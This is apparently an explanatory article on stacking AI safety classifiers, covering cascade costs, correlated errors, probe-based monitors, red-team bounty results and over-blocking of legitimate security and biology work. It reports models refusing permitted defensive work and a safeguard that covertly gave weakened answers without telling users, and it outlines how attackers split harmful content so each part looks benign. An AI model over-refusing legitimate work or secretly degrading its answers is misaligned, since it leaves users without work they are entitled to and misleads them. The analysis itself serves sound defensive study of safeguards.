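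$$R_{\text{any}}=r_1+(1-r_1)\,r_{2\mid \bar 1}\qquad F_{\text{any}}=f_1+(1-f_1)\,f_{2\mid \bar 1}$$

If it blocks only when both checks agree, they are

$$R_{\text{both}}=r_1\,r_{2\mid 1}\qquad F_{\text{both}}=f_1\,f_{2\mid 1}$$

The rules also differ in cost. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the price per prompt of the first and second checks, and $q$ the share of prompts that the first check flags. If either flag is enough to block a prompt, the second check must run on every prompt the first one passed, so the average cost per prompt is $c_1 + (1-q)c_2$. If both checks must agree, the second runs only on the prompts the first one flagged, and the average cost is $c_1 + qc_2$.

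$$C_{\text{any}}=c_1+(1-q)\,c_2\qquad C_{\text{both}}=c_1+q\,c_2$$

In the hypothetical set of one million prompts, the first classifier flags 10,940 (1.094%). The second classifier would read the other 989,060 under the first rule but only the flagged 10,940 under the second, so a cascade takes much less compute.

The second check's ordinary recall and false positive rate can be used in these formulas only if the two checks' mistakes are unrelated. The table shows what happens to the invented million if two classifiers each have 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The correlation of 0.5 lies between the 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine language models and the 0.60 that Hossain and colleagues measured among three.

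| Rule | Errors | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Either flags | Unrelated | 998 | 19,880 | 5% |
| Either flags | Correlation of 0.5 | 974 | 14,935 | 6% |
| Both flag | Unrelated | 903 | 100 | 90% |
| Both flag | Correlation of 0.5 | 926 | 5,045 | 16% |

Each rule is less effective at its main purpose when errors are correlated. If errors were independent, requiring agreement would cut wrongly blocked prompts from 9,990 to 100, but with a correlation of 0.5 it only halves them. Correlation also reduces each rule's drawback, since requiring agreement misses fewer attacks, but this effect is much smaller. The errors are probably correlated because some harmless prompts, such as crime fiction, resemble harmful ones so closely that almost any classifier flags them.

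A blocklist usually works on the "any" rule, so its value depends on what it catches that the classifier misses. Suppose a list matches 20 of the 1,000 harmful prompts. If those 20 were chosen at random, the classifier would have caught about 19 of them anyway. But if reviewers built the list from attacks the classifier had missed, like the bank role-play, all 20 could be new, and recall would rise from 95% to 97%. Even a short list can be worth having beside a good classifier, at least until the classifier is retrained to catch the same attacks.

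### Filters on both sides of the model

The same filter can check the prompt and then the answer. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six filters this way, using ten published attack methods, seven language models and 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. The table gives the results for one automated attack on Mistral-7B, a small open model. Without a filter, the model gave harmful answers to 98% of the attacks. The false positive rates come from the harmless requests, with no attack applied.

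| Filter | Attacks flagged from the prompt | Answers flagged | Passed both checks | False positive rate | Seconds per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 49% | 47% | 37% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Llama Guard | 67% | 81% | 13% | 6% | 0.03 |
| InjecGuard | 34% | 14% | 57% | 6% | 0.03 |
| Prompt Guard | 99% | 78% | 0% | 100% | 0.22 |
| o3, a general reasoning model | 23% | 86% | 5% | 14% | 7.22 |

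Llama Guard missed 33% of the prompts and 19% of the answers. If those misses were unrelated, about 6% of attacks would have passed both checks, but 13% did. The answer check caught about 61% of the attacks that the prompt check had missed, compared with 81% overall. For o3, 5% of attacks passed both checks, fewer than the 11% expected if its misses were unrelated. Assuming that misses are unrelated therefore usually overstates how well combined checks work, but a provider can find out by how much only by measuring the second check on the prompts that the first one missed.

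Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated the practical success of jailbreaks, because at least one filter could detect nearly every technique they tried. I would put less weight on detection by "at least one" filter, because Prompt Guard caught almost everything but also flagged every harmless request. A provider that used Prompt Guard and blocked on any filter's flag would block all its users. The result for o3 is more persuasive, since few attacks of any kind passed both its checks, though it cost about $0.0096 per conversation, or $9,600 for a million. The attack methods were also mostly designed to get past a model's training rather than a filter.

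### Anthropic's two-stage system

The best-documented combination in commercial use is Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its predecessor had one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and either could stop a conversation. Attackers found ways to make the prompt and the answer each look harmless on its own.

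Anthropic therefore replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then checks the answer in that context as the model writes it. An answer that looks like a recipe may mean something very different when read with the question that produced it. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model had to read the answers.

The next version put a smaller classifier in front. It cost about a third as much per exchange as the main one, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If the main classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

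$$\tfrac13+0.10\times 1\approx 0.433$$

and the first stage accounts for 0.333 of that, or 77%, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Further savings therefore had to come from the first stage. Halving the share of traffic it escalated would have cut the total by only 12%, while halving its price would have cut it by 38%.

Anthropic made the first stage almost free by replacing it with a probe of Claude's internal activations. In a calculation for an open model, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe averages its score over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set it off. When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two raw scores:

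$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

This is less strict than requiring the probe and the classifier to agree. Suppose the system blocks an exchange when the final score is above zero. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.2, so the system blocks the exchange, although the classifier alone would have let it through.

Combining a probe with a classifier works better than combining two ordinary classifiers, apparently because the probe's scores are less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores are with each other. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same attacks they used to measure success, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

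Paid attackers, who could earn up to $35,000, tested the four systems. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
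| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the final system should use about 0.055 units of compute per exchange. The earlier cascade used 0.433, or 7.9 times as much, which is consistent with the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. They also report a reduction of about 40 times compared with the exchange classifier on its own. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the safeguard adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, while the original version added 23.7%.

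Most of the fall in false alarms came before the cascade and the probe were added. Anthropic ran the final system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025, without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the original system. In the invented million exchanges, that would be 500 flags instead of 3,800. But Anthropic's rebuilt version of the original design flagged only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems flagged slightly less than the final one, but they ran on different traffic, which could explain such small differences. The cascade clearly reduced the computation needed, at a flag rate that was already low.

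Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the usual detail. That is a strong result for a system that uses so little compute. It is weaker evidence that the system is safer than its predecessors, because the counts are so small. At the oldest system's rate, the 198,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half the questions between campaigns, which makes the comparison less reliable. Persistent experts still find gaps in layered systems of this kind, as OpenAI reports they did in outside tests of its GPT-5.5 safeguards.

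### Google's and OpenAI's versions

Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a cascade with two thresholds. If $s$ is the probe's score, the verdict is

$$\begin{cases}\text{allow} & \text{if } s\le\tau_1\\ \text{ask a language model} & \text{if } \tau_1<s<\tau_2\\ \text{block} & \text{if } s\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

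With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9, for example, the bank role-play at 0.62 would go to the language model instead of straight through. The second threshold saves money on obvious attacks but leaves the probe's most confident mistakes unchecked. Anthropic's system instead sends every suspicious exchange to the second stage.

In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one such cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, this implies the language model judged only about 2% of prompts. Passing 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than either part alone, though with wide error bars. Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where averaging across the text can hide a harmful passage. Their best designs score short stretches of text and keep the highest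 score, so the rest of a long document can't dilute it.

OpenAI's first stage checks only for a topic, such as biology, and a reasoning model then assesses harm. For ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, OpenAI published separate figures for the two stages.

| Stage | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Any biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Dangerous biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

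The system's recall can't be found by multiplying the two recalls, which gives 80%. The first was measured on all biology in a sample resembling ordinary traffic, and dangerous requests could be easier or harder to recognise as biology than homework questions are. The second was measured on deliberately difficult cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. To calculate the system's recall by multiplication, OpenAI would need the first stage's recall on dangerous requests and the second stage's recall on the dangerous requests that the first had flagged.

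By September 2026 OpenAI was using both rules in one system. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several topic classifiers, some of which read the model's activations. If any of them flags a conversation, the conversation goes to the reasoning model, which decides whether to block the answer. The "any" rule suits the first stage because a false alarm there only leads to a second check. For higher-risk uses, an activation classifier can also pause an answer while the second check runs, so most users never wait for it.

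OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from training the classifiers, to make the two less likely to fail in the same way. OpenAI doesn't report how well this works. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested the model and its safeguards together. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer combination therefore refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Because the model and safeguards both changed, the results don't establish which caused the difference.

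### The invented million with a second classifier

Suppose a second classifier reads only the 10,940 prompts that the first one flagged in the hypothetical million. It flags 90% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time then reads the prompts that both classifiers flagged.

| After this stage | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
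| All traffic | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| First classifier | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Second classifier | 855 | 500 | 63% |
| One reviewer | 770 | 50 | 94% |

At one minute per prompt, the second classifier cuts the reviewer's work from 182 hours to 23. Using it also works better than requiring two reviewers to agree without a second classifier. That method confirmed as many attacks, but it mislabelled 100 harmless prompts as attacks and took almost 13,000 readings.

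Suppose the first classifier costs $0.13 per 1,000 prompts, as Qwen3Guard did in the BELLS-O tests, the second costs $0.49, as GPT-5.2 did, and the reviewer earns $15 an hour.

| Cost | One classifier and a reviewer | Two classifiers and a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | $130 | $130 |
| Second classifier | | $5 |
| Reviewer | $2,735 | $339 |
| Total | $2,865 | $474 |

The second classifier costs $5 and saves about $2,400. It also removes about 950 harmless prompts that the reviewer would have mistakenly confirmed as attacks, but it misses about 85 attacks that she would have correctly confirmed. That looks like a good trade-off for fraud, but a provider might prefer to pay for the extra 160 hours of review when a request could lead to mass casualties.

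These figures depend on the 5% rate, which applies to harmless prompts that another classifier has already wrongly flagged. A classifier that flags 5% of ordinary harmless prompts might flag 30% of these. In that case, 3,852 prompts would reach the reviewer, who would need 64 hours and would wrongly confirm about 300 harmless ones. Her 90% accuracy is also doubtful, because she too might make more mistakes on prompts that classifiers have wrongly flagged.

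### Where people fit when answers take seconds

A reviewer who needs a minute per prompt is too slow to decide whether a chatbot should answer in the next second. In the example, if the provider blocks every prompt that both classifiers flag, it immediately refuses 500 harmless ones. Human review the next day comes too late to prevent those refusals, but it reduces to 50 the number of harmless prompts that end up on a list, in the training data or on a user's record.

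Automated checks can also run late. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower reasoning model alongside a conversation, so the user doesn't have to wait and the system can still step in if it finds something unsafe. Other automated checks look for patterns that aren't visible in any single moment of a conversation, such as a series of innocent questions that add up to a plan.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists flag accounts or conversations for trained staff to assess. The staff read the surrounding conversation and look at the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer investigation or ban the user, including from other accounts. If a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

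Reviewing accounts instead of single prompts is sensible, because one flag is weak evidence. Repeated flags can also be mistaken, because the classifiers' mistakes are not independent. In the invented traffic, the two classifiers together wrongly flag about 0.05% of harmless prompts. If those mistakes were independent, only about one harmless user in 21,000 would get two or more in 20 prompts, and a second flag would be strong evidence of misuse. But a novelist working on a heist may send 20 prompts about the same robbery and trigger the same mistake in most of them. A reviewer has to read the conversation to see whether she is writing fiction or planning a robbery.

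Providers can also respond with measures other than a ban. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists closer monitoring, stricter blocking, loss of access to advanced biology or cybersecurity functions, and an invitation to apply for a programme for vetted researchers. Business customers can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone who uses the same app.

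Users can appeal, and OpenAI reviews those appeals to confirm the outcome. A provider can find wrongful bans this way, but not attacks that got through, because users who got the answer they wanted have no reason to appeal.

To find those, reviewers need to read some of the prompts that the second classifier discarded. In the example, it discards 9,585 prompts, of which 95 are harmful. A random sample of 500 of these would contain about five harmful prompts and take a little over eight hours to read. A random sample of 500 from the whole million would probably contain one or none. The harmful prompts among the discards are attacks that the first classifier recognised and the second missed, which makes them good candidates for a blocklist entry or for retraining.

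For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI set up a team to act on such discoveries and on jailbreaks found through social media and a bug bounty. The team checks that a jailbreak works and that the automated systems missed it, patches those systems, and decides whether the policy, the tests or the model needs to change.

On a large service, even a good cascade leaves more prompts than people can read. If a provider received 100 million prompts a day and its traffic resembled the invented million, the two classifiers would send 135,500 prompts a day to human review. At a minute each, that is full-time work for about 280 reviewers. The provider has to choose which flagged prompts people review, and the obvious ones to put first are those involving severe harms or accounts with repeated flags.

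## Harmless prompts that get blocked

The invented classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts on average, but the rate can vary widely between groups of users. Suppose that 5,000 of the 999,000 harmless prompts come from people who defend computer networks, and that the classifier flags 1,500 of these because they mention exploits and stolen passwords. The false positive rate is then 30% for network defenders and 0.85% for everyone else. If the provider blocks every flagged prompt, a defender who sends 20 harmless prompts a day has about six blocked each day, while anyone else who sends as many has about one blocked each week.

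Words that describe people can cause the same problem. Markov and colleagues report that an early version of OpenAI's moderation classifier gave the phrase "black women" a high score for hate. Users could therefore trigger it just by describing themselves.

### Refusals at a cyber defence competition

The best evidence about network defenders comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the data company Scale AI. It studied 2,390 real requests for legitimate defensive work from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The responses came from three models released in 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

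The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The refusal rate was highest for system hardening (43.8%), which means closing weak points in a system's configuration, followed by malware analysis (34.3%). The models refused no requests for log analysis, which involves few of the words an attacker would use.

Requests that contained one of 11 attack-related terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", were 2.72 times as likely to be refused (30.5% against 11.2%). But these rates imply that only about 120 requests contained such a term, and that they account for about 37 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals had some other cause. The comparison group seems to be all the other requests, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the ratio.

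The counting method adds some uncertainty. Software counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of a set of phrases, including "could be used for" and "potentially malicious". A helpful explanation of malware might well contain either phrase, so the software may have overcounted refusals of requests that mention attacks. Three of the researchers checked 200 responses, and their figures imply that they rejected 35 of the 100 that the software had marked as refusals and found five refusals among the other 100. They conclude that their rates are upper bounds. But marked refusals made up half of this sample and only 12.2% of the full set. If the same error rates held for the full set, the corrected total would be 0.65 × 12.2% + 0.05 × 87.8%, or about 12.3%. The overall rate may therefore be about right, but the ratio of 2.72 and the rates for particular tasks are less certain.

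The models more often refused students who said their work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission, the competition or a defending team, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those mentions from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attacks, because attackers make them too. That may be reasonable on average, but it means that honest defenders are refused more often. Scale's summary of the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), argues that the system should tell the model who is authorised, instead of relying on what a user types.

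The study measured how often models refused requests, so its rates don't apply to blocklists. A blocklist of the same 11 terms would have blocked all of the roughly 120 requests that contained one, although the models answered about 70% of them. It would have let through the other 2,270, including about 250 that the models refused.

A similarity list might block harmless security requests even when they share no obvious keywords with attacks. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. Their predictions ranked a random refused request above a random answered one 83% of the time using embeddings, but only 57% of the time using attack terms and claims of authorisation, compared with 50% for guessing. Harmless security requests may therefore be close to attacks in meaning, but the researchers didn't measure that distance, so a provider would have to test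 its own list on defenders' prompts.

### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because it is very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 came with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, usually answered instead.

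Complaints followed almost immediately. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, who wrote that the model rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* includes a writer's account of asking "What is protein?" and being switched to Opus, though the same question soon worked normally.

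By contrast, SecurityWeek reported that at least 95% of sessions in Anthropic's early data ran without any fallback. Both accounts can be true. If security and biology work made up 4% of sessions and all of those triggered a fallback, the other 96% could still run without one.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. With this "safety margin", a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic made the margin larger than for any earlier model so that it could offer Fable 5's other abilities widely.

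The safeguards made attacks harder. In an automated test that let the attacker take back a blocked message and try again, 5.4% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute still found a jailbreak for single requests within a few hours, although it didn't complete a long attack.

Anthropic later published the four categories of security work that its classifiers are meant to distinguish.

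| Category | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities, analysing malware | Allow |

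A penetration tester with a client's permission would call a block on her work a false positive, but the block is correct under these categories. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the policy, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't settle it. The complaints about blog posts and protein are different because Anthropic didn't want to block those requests for their own sake.

The margin soon caused more false alarms. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded with export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. When it returned on 1 July, a new classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said less capable models could do everything described in Amazon's report,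 so the additional false alarms probably prevented little direct harm, though the new classifier was part of Anthropic's answer to the government's concerns.

AI researchers objected most strongly to a safeguard that users couldn't see. When Fable 5 detected certain work on developing frontier language models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without saying so. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics felt a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't. Users can't report a mistake they don't know about, so nobody outside the company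 could check how rare the false positives were. Anthropic apologised the day after the release and made the safeguard visible, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers.

Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology prompts. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the classifier's rules to specify in detail which harmless uses are exempt, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results should now mostly get through, but professional work in virology, toxicology or molecular design still triggers a fallback. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no recall figure, so it is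 unclear whether more of them now get through.

### Training on matched pairs

A classifier learns to treat a word as suspicious if it appears mostly in harmful training examples. One way to prevent this is to pair each harmful example with a harmless one that uses the same vocabulary. For example, a request for a bank scam text could be paired with a request for a notice warning customers about texts that ask for passwords. If "password" appears equally often in harmful and harmless examples, the word alone no longer helps the classifier tell them apart.

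OpenAI's 2022 template sentences about groups of people and objects work in this way. They improved the classifier's detection of hateful content, but the detection score doesn't measure false alarms about particular groups. Markov and colleagues report only that the bias fell to some degree.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard classifier built around such pairs. Its developers divided their policy into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, they generated harmless counterparts that kept the topic and vocabulary but changed the intent or framing, for example to journalism or defensive security. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller 0.8-billion-parameter version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Its average F1 was higher than that of any other open guard the developers tested, including some over 30 times its size.

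These results are promising, but they can't be credited to the pairs alone because the training also included multilingual and adversarial examples. A 4.3% false positive rate would mean about 43,000 wrongly flagged prompts in the hypothetical million prompts, although ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify than benchmark prompts.

Pairing discards some evidence, because a word like "password" is more common in harmful prompts than in harmless ones. But in the invented traffic, only about 1% of the prompts that contain the word are harmful, so the provider loses little by ignoring it.

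### Fallback, appeals and verified access

No training method can teach a classifier to distinguish between two people who send the same words for different purposes. A provider can make wrongful blocks less harmful, correct them afterwards or find out more about the user.

Blocking a harmless prompt disrupts the user less if another model answers it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice, gets an answer from an Opus model and can switch back, although the original request may trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. Anthropic expects Opus to give helpful answers to most legitimate requests, but doesn't say how much worse those answers are than Fable 5's.

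Falling back to a weaker model makes sense only if the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability. A weaker model can write the bank scam text well enough, so the provider still has to refuse requests for fraud. The provider could instead show a warning and let the user continue, but a scammer would click through it.

Appeals can correct wrongful blocks after they happen. Anthropic invites users to report wrongful blocks and uses the reports to improve its classifiers, but it doesn't promise that a person will review each case. Reviewing every case might be practical. In the invented traffic, the two classifiers together flag 500 harmless prompts and 855 harmful ones. If the provider blocks them all, and 20% of the harmless users and 5% of the harmful ones appeal, a reviewer would have 143 cases. At a minute each, they would take less than two and a half hours. If she is right 90%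 of the time, she unblocks 90 harmless prompts and about four harmful ones. The 400 harmless users who didn't appeal get no benefit, and even a successful appeal may come too late for someone defending against a cyberattack in progress.

With verified access, the provider checks evidence of a user's authorisation instead of relying on a typed claim. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026.

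| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

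The programme covers recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but its list doesn't include Fable. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic keeps participants' data to monitor misuse, with exceptions for some organisations. It warns that approved users may still sometimes be blocked wrongly.

Verification can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours later. The newsletter suggests that early approvals went to people with a public record, such as published vulnerabilities or conference talks. If so, the students in Scale's study might have struggled to qualify then, though individuals can now apply for the lowest tier.

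Some users reject the application process altogether. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes how a safeguard stopped Claude while he was fixing a security flaw in his own product. He objects to handing over his passport, giving up control of his data and waiting days for an approval that may not come. He fixed the flaw with GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic lists fixing a known vulnerability as a benign use, so a more precise classifier would have helped him more than a faster application process.

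### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Whatever remedies it uses, a provider has to decide how suspicious a prompt must be before it acts. Let $p$ be the probability that the prompt is harmful, $C_{fp}$ the cost of a wrongful block and $C_{fn}$ the cost of a missed attack. Blocking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{fp}$, and letting the prompt through has an expected cost of $p\,C_{fn}$. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

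$$p>\frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp}+C_{fn}}$$

Suppose a wrongful block costs $1 and a missed scam request costs $19. The provider should then block a prompt when the probability that it is harmful exceeds 1/20, or 5%. About 9% of the prompts flagged by the invented classifier are harmful, so the provider should block them all if it knows nothing more about them. Blocking them would cost $9,990 in wrongful blocks, while letting them through would cost $18,050 in missed scam requests. If a missed scam request cost only $9, the threshold would be 10%, and letting the flagged prompts through would cost slightly less than blocking them.

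The rule needs a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Suppose the scores are accurate for a test set in which half the prompts are harmful. The bank role-play's score of 0.62 then corresponds to odds of 0.62 to 0.38, or 1.63 to 1. In traffic with one harmful prompt per 999 harmless ones, the odds are 999 times lower, and the probability of harm is about 0.16%. A prompt would need a score of about 0.98 to reach the 5% threshold.

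The same formula applies to verified access and fallback. If harmful requests are rarer among verified users, the same score means a lower probability of harm, so the provider can block fewer of their prompts. Fallback lowers the cost of flagging a harmless prompt. If being switched to a weaker model costs a harmless user 20 cents, compared with $1 for being blocked, the threshold falls from 5% to about 1%, provided the weaker model prevents the harm as well as a block would. A provider that uses fallback can therefore justify flagging more prompts.

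People disagree about which harms to use in the formula for missed attacks and wrongful blocks. Anthropic says it blocked almost all biology questions at launch because misuse could be catastrophic. If a missed attack does ten million times as much harm as a wrongful block, the threshold for blocking is about a one in ten million chance of an attack, and nearly every biology question exceeds it. Nobody can reliably measure such a harm or estimate such small probabilities, so the result depends largely on the assumptions.

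The harm from a missed attack also depends on what the attacker could do without the model. The engineer who switched to GLM 5.3 argues that criminals already use models without safeguards. Anthropic partly agrees, since it aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and to let it find the rest. It is harder to tell how many of the requests it blocks would give an attacker anything new.

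Blocking a harmless prompt can do more than frustrate a user. Campbell and colleagues point out that an automated agent defending a network may be unable to rephrase a refused request, which could leave the system exposed. The block would then help an attacker and might harm the network's users, who never sent a prompt.

Some of this harm falls on people outside the company that sets the threshold, and critics suspect that the company sometimes benefits from blocking. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Anthropic said it set those limits to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms.

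Finally, the formula gives 1,500 wrongful blocks the same weight whether they fall on 1,500 people or on a few dozen network defenders. Someone who is blocked six times a day may give up on the service, so each block probably does more harm when the same people are blocked repeatedly. To account for this, a provider has to measure false positives separately for groups whose work or identity involves words that also appear in attacks, and give more weight to wrongful blocks in those groups.
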